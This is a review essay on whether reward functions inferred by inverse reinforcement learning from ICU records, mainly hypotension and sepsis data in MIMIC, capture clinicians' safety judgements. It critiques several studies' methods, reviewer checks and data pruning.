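# Whether reward functions inferred from clinical practice capture clinicians' safety judgements

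## How objectives are inferred from clinical records, and what counts as a safety judgement

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer, from recorded decisions, an objective that would explain them. A common medical example is an intensive care patient with low blood pressure. The doctor can wait, give fluid into a vein, or give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Waiting risks organ damage if the pressure stays low, extra fluid can collect in the lungs, and a vasopressor can cause other harm. The hospital's computer stores what the doctor did, but much less about why. IRL researchers use thousands of these records to estimate what doctors seem to be aiming for, hoping that the estimate can guide an advice system or help assess a trainee. These researchers disagree about how closely the inferred objectives match what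 clinicians regard as safe.

Asking doctors for their aims can give an incomplete answer, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) explain in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*. An intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) might say that a vasopressor is given to raise blood pressure, but not mention that the dose must also stay low enough to avoid shock caused by the drug itself. People leave out what seems obvious to them, and a reward function based only on the stated aim would not penalise high doses. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, also wanted to find out whether clinicians' "true" goals match the ones they state.

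### States, actions and rewards

IRL uses terms from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total score over time. Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, apply these terms to medicine. The state is the patient's condition at one moment, as far as the data describe it. An action is a treatment or doing nothing. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the clinician acts, so in effect it represents the patient's biology.

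In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study patients with low blood pressure. They build each hourly state from the time and 14 clinical variables, including urine output, lactate and mean arterial pressure (MAP), which is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). The four actions are no treatment, a vasopressor, a rapid dose of fluid, or both together. A patient's sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

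A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the decision-maker takes in each state, or how likely each action is. The modeller treats the decision-maker as trying to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 24 hours counts for about 79% of the same reward now. The long-run value of an action, written Q, is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action and following the policy from then on. Giving a vasopressor may reduce the reward this hour and still have a higher Q than withholding it, because it prevents organ damage by tomorrow.

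### From decisions back to rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for a good policy under a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from an expert's behaviour. Chadi and Mousannif (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, describe the task as finding reward functions whose policy comes as close as possible to the expert's. This only makes sense if the expert acted well, or nearly so. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, state this assumption. They use "presumably optimal" treatment trajectories to infer the rewards that clinicians "have in mind" when they take patients off a ventilator or set a dose of sedative.

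Taken literally, the assumption breaks at once, because doctors facing the same numbers do different things. Maximum-entropy IRL, the most popular version, copes by making the choice probabilistic. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how: the model adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the decision-maker's reward, so that departures from the best action count as random mistakes. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q):

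P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the doctor in state s. Q itself combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

E stands for the average over the states s′ that the patient may reach next. An action with a higher Q is more likely, but no action ever has a probability of exactly zero. In its simplest form the fitting goes like this:

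1. The researcher picks features that might matter, such as hours with a MAP below 60 or total vasopressor dose, and gives each a starting weight. The weighted sum is the first guess at the reward function.
2. Working back from the last time step, the algorithm computes Q for every state and action under those weights, and from Q a policy.
3. It adds up the features which that policy would produce and compares them with the totals in the records.
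4. It shifts each weight in proportion to the difference. If the recorded patients averaged two hours below 60 and the trial policy leaves them there for five, the weight on those hours falls, and low pressure becomes more costly.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the totals agree.

Newer versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network and fit it by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. With either form, different reward functions can fit the same decisions.

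Step 3 is difficult in medicine because nobody can try a half-finished policy on patients to see what it produces. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez simulate the result instead. For each state, they find similar patients who received the same treatment and use what happened next to one of them. Benac and colleagues use no simulator and require the equations for Q to hold approximately across the recorded transitions. So an inferred reward depends on an estimate of how patients respond to treatment, as well as on what the doctors did.

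### What an 80% treatment rate implies

Suppose that doctors treat 80% of patients whose MAP is 55 and wait with the other 20%, and that nothing after this one decision matters. With a single step there is no future to discount, so Q is simply the reward. The formula gives

exp(Q_treat) / exp(Q_wait) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

and therefore Q_treat − Q_wait = ln 4, or about 1.39. Under the model, treating at that pressure is worth 1.39 more than waiting.

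That number measures only how lopsided the choices are. A 60% treatment rate would give 0.41, a 99% rate 4.60, and an even split zero. The number's scale depends on how much randomness the modeller allows, not on a clinical unit such as mm Hg or lives saved. Benac and colleagues divide Q by a "temperature" of 0.3 before exponentiating, so an 80% treatment rate gives a gap of about 0.42 on their scale. Only the difference between the two values affects the fit. Values of 101.39 and 100 fit exactly as well as 1.39 and 0, so the gap doesn't show whether waiting is harmless or very harmful.

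The formula also can't distinguish between different explanations of the 80%. Every doctor might treat four times in five, or four doctors in five might always treat and the fifth never. Or they might all agree, and treat the 80% of patients who looked ill at the bedside in some way the dataset doesn't record. The formula gives 1.39 in each case, although "a random mistake" poorly describes the waiting in at least two of them. The doctors who treated may well also have thought that waiting was safe, but less good than treating.

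### Four ways to obtain an objective

Researchers often discuss four approaches together, but each gets its objective from a different source, and a result about one may be weak evidence about the others.

In imitation learning, a model learns to predict the doctor's action from the patient's state, without needing to infer an objective. It can therefore reproduce a habit without representing what the habit is for. Researchers usually score it by action matching, the share of recorded decisions that the learned policy reproduces. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's imitation model reached about 74% across 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid dose. Researchers also score policies from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by action matching, which is probably one reason people confuse the two methods.

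Inferring a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the strict sense. Clinicians can inspect the inferred function, or a developer can use it to train a new policy with reinforcement learning (RL).

Writing a reward by hand is far more common in medical RL than inferring one. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the simplest example, a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, report that designers usually combine long-term rewards like this with short-term ones based on a severity score. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) tries three hand-written rewards on the same low-blood-pressure problem: one uses mean arterial pressure and urine volume,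 one the estimated probability of death, and one whether the patient left intensive care alive. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024), the reward for treating sepsis falls when a patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, rises. Clinicians may well have advised on such formulas, but none of them was inferred from clinicians' decisions.

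The distinction between hand-written and inferred rewards matters most when a system fails. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis system with a SOFA-based reward that came to recommend less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated these patients aggressively, but the patients had high SOFA scores because they were so ill, and the penalty for high scores lowered the apparent value of the treatment. The records contained no untreated severe cases for comparison. This failure is good evidence against that hand-written reward, but not evidence about what an inferred reward would have done.

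The remaining approach is to learn a reward from comparisons, which Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, list separately from both IRL and rewards engineered from outcomes. People look at two stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the algorithm fits a reward that ranks the preferred one higher. The usual formula has the same shape as the one above, so if 80% of clinicians call treating at 55 safer than waiting, the gap is again 1.39. This gap comes from clinicians' stated judgements, however, whereas the earlier one came from counting what they did on a shift. Gleave and Toyer note that comparisons can settle matters that demonstrations leave open, but require more mental work from the people who answer. Templin and colleagues add that researchers have tried the approach for treatment recommendation mainly in simulation.

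### What counts as a safety judgement

A safety judgement here means a clinician's considered verdict that an action or a state is acceptable or unacceptable because of the harm it risks. A preference for the cheaper drug or a habit of the ward does not count. An endorsed judgement is a safety judgement that the clinician would stand by on reflection, with the relevant facts and without time pressure. For example, a doctor might leave a patient at a MAP of 55 for two hours because another patient is bleeding, then say the next morning that the first patient needed a vasopressor. The doctor's recorded practice is to wait, even though their endorsed judgement is to treat.

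Such judgements take several forms, and a reward function holds some of them better than others.

The plainest kind of safety judgement is that an action is forbidden. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) gives an example from a policy trained by ordinary RL, without IRL. In most of the simulated trajectories, the patient left intensive care while still on a vasopressor, whereas clinicians expect to wean a patient off the drug and monitor them first. A reward function can express this rule as a large penalty, but enough reward elsewhere will outweigh it. In the single-step model, an action that doctors avoid 999 times in 1,000 has a reward only 6.9 lower than its alternative, and a true prohibition would need an infinite gap. A constraint, meaning a limit that holds whatever the reward for crossing it, fits the rule better, but it is not part of the reward function. Also, when everyone obeys a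 rule, the records contain no violations from which to learn how bad one would be.

A threshold marks the point where a state stops being acceptable. The intensivists whom Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez interviewed tended to see a blood pressure as either acceptable or concerning, so the researchers built steps into their reward. They divided five measurements into low, medium and high ranges, let the algorithm place the boundaries, and allowed each of the 243 combinations to have its own value. A reward proportional to mean arterial pressure cannot represent a threshold, because it treats a fall from 90 to 85 mm Hg the same as a fall from 60 to 55. Not every cut-off in a paper is a threshold of this kind. Benac and colleagues use 65 mm Hg to select patients for their dataset, and do not offer it as a treatment limit.

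Clinicians can rank two cases without naming a threshold. For example, they might say that a patient with a blood pressure of 58 mmHg who has stopped passing urine is in more danger than one at 54 mmHg who is alert and passing plenty. Every reward function ranks all states, so it will also rank these two patients. But the exp(Q) formula compares only the actions available for a single patient, so if doctors would treat both patients, their choices are consistent with either ranking. The intensivist who reviewed Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's learned reward disagreed with it where it penalised creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, more heavily than blood pressure.

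The same reviewer drew attention to a form of safety judgement that is easy to miss, the margin doctors keep above a dangerous state. The algorithm had placed the boundary for low blood pressure at around 47, lower than he expected. He could make sense of it as a state to avoid, since a doctor might act at 55 to keep the pressure from reaching 47. As an invented example, suppose the reward is −10 for a pressure of 47, −1 for giving a vasopressor and 0 for a pressure of 55. If waiting at 55 carries a 30% risk of a fall to 47 and treating cuts the risk to 5%, then waiting has a value of −3 and treating −1.5, and the formula predicts that doctors will treat about 82% of the time. If the estimated risk of waiting is instead 10%, with the reward unchanged, waiting has a value of −1 and the treatment rate drops to 38%. The margin comes from the reward together with the forecast, so anyone who read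 a safety limit off the reward alone would get 47.

### The MIMIC databases

Much of the intensive care research draws on one source, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), which holds de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The older release, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), covers more than forty thousand critical care patients between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Researchers then select the cases they want. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez kept 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III, with records in half-hour steps, and Benac and colleagues kept 1,684 stays from MIMIC-IV, with records in hourly steps.

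MIMIC's tables hold vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, fluids and procedures. Free-text notes are in a separate dataset that researchers must link themselves. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left the data uncleaned, and warn that implausible values may occur. The staff identifiers are a bigger limitation for inferring a doctor's objective, because in the intensive care tables they mark the person who documented an event, who may not be the person who carried it out. A reward inferred from MIMIC therefore describes a blend of many people's decisions in one hospital, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge of their own "clinician policy". The published description also lists no table dedicated to clinicians' judgements of whether a decision was safe.

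### Three views

Some researchers hold that practice reveals what clinicians value, so a reward function that fits their decisions well already captures their concern for safety. Others hold that recorded practice needs correcting before anyone learns from it, because the records mix sound judgement with mistakes and with decisions whose reasons are missing from the data. A third view is that safety must be stated separately, as constraints or explicit verdicts that no amount of reward can override. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* partly follows this view, since it keeps limits on treatment separate from its hand-written reward but infers those limits from recorded behaviour.

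## The view that practice reveals what clinicians value

The case for learning from practice starts with the goals people leave out when they try to list them, such as keeping a vasopressor dose low. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez add that raising blood pressure for a while is useless if the patient then dies in intensive care, and that few doctors would think to list avoiding this as a goal either. They think no one can supply a complete list.

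A doctor who forgets to mention a goal still acts on it, and the hospital records the action. As an invented example, suppose that a patient can have a low, medium or high dose of vasopressor. A researcher who has heard only about blood pressure gives these doses rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The exp(Q) formula then predicts that doctors will choose the high dose 67% of the time and the low dose 9%. If they actually choose the high dose 10% of the time and the low dose 60%, something must count against the high dose. To fit those choices, the reward function needs a penalty about 3.8 larger for the high dose than for the low one. The doctors never named a cost, but their choices imply one. (The 3.8 is only as good as the 1, 2 and 3 the researcher started from, since the choices fix the net value of each dose and not its benefit and cost separately.)

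Yu and colleagues see a similar problem even where there are written guidelines. Guidelines give exact conditions for extubation, the removal of a patient's breathing tube, but clinicians usually rely on personal experience to prioritize those conditions. A doctor may know every condition but be unable to say how many extra hours on a ventilator are worth a lower risk of having to put the tube back. On this view, IRL can estimate that trade-off from patient records.

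Holders of the view also prefer a model that learns clinicians' goals to one that learns their treatment rules. A model that has only learned to give a vasopressor when blood pressure is low cannot guide care when different treatments are available. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, argue that an inferred goal can carry over to a hospital with different protocols, and that clinicians can inspect the goal and object to it.

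This view assumes, as Templin and colleagues state, that clinicians' behaviour encodes a coherent reward and that the records cover enough of their decisions. There is good evidence that clinical practice reflects safety judgements, but much weaker evidence that inverse reinforcement learning recovers them.

### A safety habit that a hand-written reward missed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence for this view, although it used a hand-written reward rather than an inferred one. The study applied ordinary RL to MIMIC-III records. Its reward depends on changes in lactate and in the SOFA score for organ failure, plus a large bonus for survival or penalty for death at the end. The reward has no term for abrupt dose changes, which matter because norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds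 or minutes. A sudden increase can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse. Clinicians therefore raise and lower the dose gradually.

The learned policy chose among five vasopressor levels, from none to a level with a median dose of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Jia and colleagues counted the test patients whose dose went from the bottom level to the top, or back, in a single step. Clinicians made such a change for 57 of 2,160 patients (2.6%), while the policy recommended one for 756 (35%). The policy also recommended a vasopressor 38% of the time, whereas clinicians gave one 15% of the time.

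Anyone who judged the policy by its own reward would have missed the problem, because Jia and colleagues estimated the policy's value at 10.9, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians.

Jia and colleagues then revised the policy by adding the change from the previous dose to the patient's state and an explicit penalty for the largest jumps to the loss function. The number of patients with a maximum jump fell to 170, or 7.9%, which is still about three times the clinicians' rate. The policy's estimated value under the original reward also fell, to 8.07, so that reward still ranked the more dangerous policy higher. Because they made both changes at once, their result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

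*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* reports a similar gap with a different algorithm and another hand-written reward. Dose changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute made up 2.45% of physicians' decisions and 21% of the recommendations from a policy without constraints. These changes disappeared under a limit on treatment inferred from the physicians' records. But the new policy never recommended a dose above 0.11, while typical doses run from 0.1 to 0.2 and physicians went above 0.75 in 2.27% of cases. Its doses were too low to allow such large changes, so the result doesn't show that the policy learned from practice to change doses gradually.

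Both results show that clinicians' records contain a safety habit that an outcome-based reward can miss. But Jia and colleagues already knew from clinical practice that sudden dose changes were dangerous, so they looked for them and wrote the penalty themselves rather than inferring it from the records. An IRL algorithm could have found the habit only if its state or action included the previous dose. Otherwise, a jump from no dose to the top level looks the same as a continued high dose.

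### Inferring a reward that clinicians can read

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tried to infer clinicians' goals from the records of 16,502 patients. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two models against each other. One is a treatment policy, which starts as an imitation of the clinicians so that its early decisions stay close to the data. The other is a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the policy's simulated patient histories from the recorded ones. The algorithm converts the discriminator's outputs into a reward that is higher for steps that look like real care, then retrains the policy to increase that reward. The process repeats until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the simulated histories from the recorded ones.

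The resulting reward includes an adjustment for how patients change from one half-hour to the next. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez separate this adjustment from the part they want clinicians to read, which depends only on the patient's condition. One version represents that part with an ordinary neural network. The readable version uses something like a decision tree over mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate. The researchers chose these five features with clinicians, and used few because each extra feature triples the number of combinations. They also penalised non-zero values during training, so only about 73 of the 243 combinations had a reward worth interpreting.

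The paper opens with an example of a tacit goal, in which a doctor forgets to mention the danger of a high vasopressor dose. But none of the readable reward's five features is a dose, so it can't directly penalize giving too much of the drug. It can reflect the danger only indirectly, for example if high doses tend to precede a faster heart rate.

On patients held out from training, the less readable version matched the clinicians' choice among 25 dose combinations 71.1% of the time, and the readable version matched it 64.4% of the time. Both did worse than the plain imitation model they started from, which matched it 73.7% of the time. Many of the errors were off by one dose level for either fluid or vasopressor. The main mismatches came at higher doses, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that five features are too few for extreme cases, in which clinicians may be weighing many other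 factors. The poor fit at high doses is worrying because the risk of drug-induced shock should matter most there.

### What one intensivist made of it

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the readable reward to a practising intensivist to compare its low, medium and high ranges with those that lead clinicians to intensify treatment. He agreed with the upper range for blood pressure, and the cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The reward also rose with blood pressure and urine output, and he confirmed that clinicians give vasopressors and fluids to raise both.

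The cut-off near 47 for low blood pressure surprised him, and the ranges for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also differed from his own. He suggested that the two treatments mainly target blood pressure and urine, so the records might contain weaker signals about the other measurements. The general trends for those three measurements fit his idea of better health, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez think that clinicians may be protecting them unintentionally. Overall, the review made him more confident about choosing a reward for RL.

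He objected to the heavy penalty on creatinine in the middle of the scale, pointing out that vasopressors and fluids can do little about creatinine. The researchers' explanation is that the reward only approximately reproduces what clinicians do, so some of its values may be wrong.

The biggest problem with this review is that the intensivist saw the inferred cut-off before anyone asked him for his own. He had expected a cut-off above 47, and then found a reason why 47 might be right. The same reason would have supported a cut-off of 40, since a doctor might equally act at 55 to avoid 40. A cut-off nearer his own would have needed no explanation. It is hard to say which number, short of an absurd one, would have counted against the reward. If he had written down his cut-offs first, the disagreement would have been a simple difference in mm Hg.

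Only one intensivist served as reviewer. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that no widespread consensus exists on how to apply the guidelines for low blood pressure, so another intensivist might have rejected the 47 or defended the creatinine penalty. With one opinion, nobody can tell whether a mismatch reflects a bad reward or an ordinary disagreement between doctors. Clinicians had also helped to choose the five features, and the division into ranges was based on interviews with intensivists, so some of the agreement was built in before the algorithm was applied to any data.

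He agreed with the lowest rewards, which went to patients with low blood pressure, little urine and a fast heart rate. Almost any score of illness severity would rank these patients worst, even one that ignored how clinicians treat them. The reward was least reliable for the harder judgements in between, such as when blood pressure is acceptable but urine output is falling. When the researchers reran the algorithm, the combinations at the extremes stayed much the same, but the order of those in the middle changed. About 170 combinations had values close to zero, partly because the training had pushed them there.

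He reviewed the version that fitted clinicians' decisions less well. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez didn't show him the better-fitting version, the 71.1% model, because they had no clear way to summarise it. When they approximated its reward with a decision tree of 243 leaves, the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the tree captured very little of the reward. His approval is therefore not evidence for that model.

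Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez would probably accept much of this. They present their reward as a starting point for clinicians and acknowledge that other readable rewards might explain the same decisions. They rely on human inspection to catch parts that make no sense, and the intensivist did catch the creatinine penalty. That review is a decent argument for showing inferred rewards to clinicians, but it gives little support for trusting a reward that no clinician has examined.

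### Inferring weights for ventilation and sedation

Yu and colleagues left much less for the algorithm to infer. They wrote the terms of the reward themselves, with guidance from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and used IRL only to find seven weights that add up to 1. The decisions used to infer the weights came from MIMIC-III, so the terms reflect one hospital's guidelines and the weights another's practice. They used 707 admissions of ventilated patients who received the sedative propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing. At each step, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four sedation levels to use.

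Their first method, which compared totals much like the step-by-step procedure for maximum-entropy IRL, never converged. They attributed this to features such as the length of stay and the number of times the tube went in or out, which also depend on ward shortages and doctors' personal preferences. This is awkward for the view that actions are evidence of values, because a doctor who moves a patient on when the ward is full isn't revealing what they think is safe.

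They then switched to Bayesian IRL, which searches for weights that make the recorded actions probable. It gave the weights below. Equal weighting would have given each term 0.14.

| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Reward for vital signs within a reasonable range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for a sharp change in a vital sign | 0.06 |
| Reward for taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
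| Reward for keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it when the oxygen-related conditions are not met | 0.08 |
| Further time on the ventilator, described as a cost | 0.28 |
| Penalty for going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to limiting time on the ventilator. The weights in their table are rather alarming if read as safety judgements. The three penalties for things going wrong have a combined weight of 0.16, down from 0.43 under equal weights. A heart rate well outside its range for one step carries a penalty of about 0.26, which is 13 times the direct penalty for putting a patient back on the ventilator. Few clinicians seem likely to endorse that ratio, and Yu and colleagues don't report asking any.

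Yu and colleagues describe the term with the largest weight as a cost, but their printed formula adds it to the reward. If their code followed the formula, the inferred reward most strongly favours keeping patients on the ventilator, which is the opposite of their interpretation. A clinician would need to know whether the formula or the interpretation is right before judging anything else in the result.

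The main check on the inferred weights was action matching, which barely distinguishes them from equal weights. The policy learned from the inferred reward matched 53.9% of the doctors' combined decisions, and the policy learned from equal weights matched 53.5%. Three sets of random weights matched only 14% to 24%, so the choice of weights can matter. But the inferred and equal weights are very different and fitted almost equally well, which leaves little reason to read the inferred weights as the priorities that doctors "have in mind".

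The 99.7% match on ventilation decisions may be no better than a rule that always leaves the ventilator as it was would achieve. The test data contain about 150,000 steps from 141 admissions, or more than 1,000 steps per admission. If patients went on or off the ventilator three times per admission, that rule would also match about 99.7% of decisions.

Yu and colleagues also split the test patients by how well their care had gone. They counted treatment as expert if the patient needed the breathing tube only once and then passed tests of breathing without help. Their policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for these patients, but 63.4% for patients who needed the tube more than once, whose treatment they considered to include wrong decisions. Equal weights produced almost the same difference, so it may come from the patients and not from the inferred reward. Still, a method for learning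 what good clinicians value should ideally do best on the cases its designers regard as good care.

### Newer studies check outcomes instead

Later work doesn't seem to have repeated the intensivist's review with more clinicians, or with clinicians who state their own thresholds first. *OMG-RL* (2024) learns a reward meant to reflect clinicians' intentions when they dose heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It tests whether the resulting policy improves a laboratory measure of clotting time. That may well be a useful test of the policy, but a policy can improve a laboratory value even if the learned reward doesn't reflect doctors' reasons for choosing a dose.

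Clinicians had a larger role in *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025), though at an earlier stage. They helped write rules that mark some treatment steps as poor, for example when organ failure and lactate both worsen and blood pressure is outside a set range. The researchers used these rules to build better and worse policies, then fitted a reward that ranks the better ones higher. To check the reward, they tested whether its average values were higher for patients who survived than for those who died, and they were. They did not report asking clinicians whether the values for particular states or treatments looked right.

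The recent study closest to a clinician review is by Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They learn a reward from comparisons between patients. A language model produces these comparisons by reading discharge summaries and scoring each patient's course from 1 to 5. This avoids one weakness of learning from actions, because a summary can record what a doctor thought of the patient's response to treatment. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries, so the study has more reviewers than Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had, and a way to measure how far they agree. But the clinicians checked the scores used to learn the reward, not the learned reward itself. The scores also grade how the patient fared, with 5 for a good recovery, so a patient unharmed by a reckless jump in vasopressor dose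 could still get a 5.

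## The view that practice must be corrected before it is learned from

Hospital records contain oversights and bad decisions, which IRL has to fit along with the good decisions. Suppose again that doctors treat 80 of 100 patients with a MAP of 55 and leave 20 untreated, but that ten of those 20 went untreated because nobody got round to checking them. If IRL is fitted to all 100 decisions, the reward for treating exceeds the reward for waiting by ln 4, or 1.39. Without the ten oversights, the gap would be ln 8, or 2.08. The doctors' judgement is the same in both cases, but the oversights make them look less sure of it.

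Holders of this view want to remove such decisions, or give them less weight, before or while inferring a reward. There is some evidence that this helps. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) develops methods for learning from the records of tutoring software and hospitals. Adding poor examples improved the learned policies when the examples were ranked by quality and worsened them otherwise. A later version that gives each decision its own weight did better still on three clinical datasets.

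Correcting practice is difficult because hospital records don't label which decisions were poor. Researchers therefore have to supply their own standard of good practice, and each standard they have tried can fail.

### Pruning unusual care

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, use the behaviour of most clinicians as their standard. They took 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis (organ failure caused by infection) from MIMIC-IV. For each condition, they sorted the patients' measurements into 200 states, then did the following:

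1. Infer a reward from all the trajectories with maximum-entropy IRL. Each state gets a value between −1 and 1.
2. At each step, compare the clinician's treatment with the best treatment under that reward.
3. Combine the shortfalls over the whole trajectory into a score.
4. Drop the half of the trajectories with the worst scores.
5. Infer the reward again from the rest.

The score for a trajectory with n steps is

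C = (∏ exp(r_sel(t) − r_opt(t)))^(1/n)

Here r_sel(t) is the expected reward of the treatment the clinician selected at step t, and r_opt(t) is the expected reward of the best treatment. The score is the exponential of the negative of the average shortfall, r_opt(t) − r_sel(t), so a trajectory with the best treatment at every step scores 1. If a clinician makes four decisions and chooses the best treatment in three but falls 0.4 short in the fourth, the average shortfall is 0.1 and the score is about 0.90.

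The score doesn't depend on whether the patient survived. Bovenzi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because some clinicians may get sicker patients than others. But the expected reward covers only the patient's next state, so a treatment that makes the patient slightly worse now and much better tomorrow can lower the score.

In the hypotension data, when pruning changed a state's reward, it often raised it. The 25 states with the highest rewards hardly changed, with an average MAP of 68.6 before pruning and 68.8 after. In the 25 states with the lowest rewards, the average level of ALT, a liver enzyme, rose from 400 to 813 units per litre, indicating much worse liver damage. When Bovenzi and colleagues instead dropped half the trajectories at random, ALT in the lowest-reward states rose only from 308 to 326, so the ranking seems to pick out something systematic. In the sepsis data,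 the rewards differed a lot between the first and second inferences, and did so consistently when the procedure was repeated, but the changes showed no clear direction.

These changes do not seem to give a better account of what clinicians think is safe. In the hypotension data after pruning, the worst states had a higher average MAP (76) than the best states (69). The spread was very wide, so a few states with extreme readings may explain this, but the result is odd for a reward about treating low blood pressure. Bovenzi and colleagues also report that the trends hold whether they keep 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories. Yet in their table for the 20% setting, the average heart rate in the best states rises from 77 to 103 beats per minute, which is above the normal range.

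Independent evidence that the pruned trajectories contained bad care would greatly strengthen the case for pruning. Bovenzi and colleagues found no significant link between pruning and death in hospital in either the hypotension group (p = 0.29) or the sepsis group (p = 0.51). They argue, reasonably, that death is a crude measure of a clinician's decisions. Trajectories with low scores did tend to end in states with low rewards, but this is weak confirmation because the rewards and the scores came from the same kind of inference.

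### Uneven effects across patient groups

Pruning removed similar shares of trajectories from most demographic groups, although it removed more from Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis. The estimated cost of departing from the consensus treatment was less even. Among hypotension patients, it was larger for Black patients than for White patients by 0.0098 (p = 0.026), and larger for patients on Medicaid than for those on Medicare by 0.0111. Single patients also had a larger estimated cost than married, divorced or widowed ones. (The paper's introduction places the uneven effect in sepsis, but its results and discussion place it in hypotension.)

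Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from consensus treatment and that the difference suggests unequal care. They may well be right, and other research has found such inequalities. But "benefit" here means a higher inferred reward, not better health. Also, 3,843 of the 4,488 hypotension patients were White, so the consensus mostly describes how clinicians treat White patients. The same numbers could appear if clinicians treated Black patients worse, or if they correctly adjusted treatment for something the 200 states leave out.

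### How pruning removes a careful minority

In an invented example, 100 doctors each make one decision about a different patient with a mean arterial pressure of 62 mmHg. Seventy wait, and the other 30 give a vasopressor early because they want a wider margin above dangerous pressures.

The first round of inference sets the reward for waiting ln(70/30), or 0.85, above the reward for early treatment. Each decision to wait scores 1, and each early treatment scores exp(−0.85), or 0.43. Dropping the lowest-scoring half removes all 30 early treatments and 20 of the decisions to wait. The remaining 50 doctors all waited, so nothing in the data limits how far the next round can raise the reward for waiting. The result is close to a ban on early treatment, although 30% of the doctors chose it.

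Suppose that 14 of the 70 patients whose doctors waited suffered kidney damage (20%), compared with 3 of the 30 treated early (10%). The scores would be the same, because they measure how unusual a decision is, not what happened to the patient. They would also be the same if the 30 doctors had been careless, which is the case pruning is meant for, since careful and careless doctors can both make unusual decisions.

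Removal would be less clean in practice, because real trajectories contain many decisions and Bovenzi and colleagues attach rewards to states. But a doctor who always treats earlier than colleagues would still score slightly lower at every such decision. The method also discards half the trajectories however many contain mistakes, even in a hospital with no bad care.

Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have no clear consensus, and that a wrong initial reward could lead to pruning the wrong data. They suggest starting the inference from several random points, or pruning a little at a time over more rounds. Either change would make the results more stable, but the data from the 30 doctors in the example would still be pruned, because those doctors would have the lowest scores every time.

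### Consensus is not correctness

The majority of clinicians have been wrong many times. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched 3,017 trials and found 396 established practices, 45 of them in critical care, that were no better than an older or lesser treatment. About 1,640 of the trials tested an established practice, so roughly a quarter of those showed that the practice was no better. The share across all of medicine is probably lower, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt.

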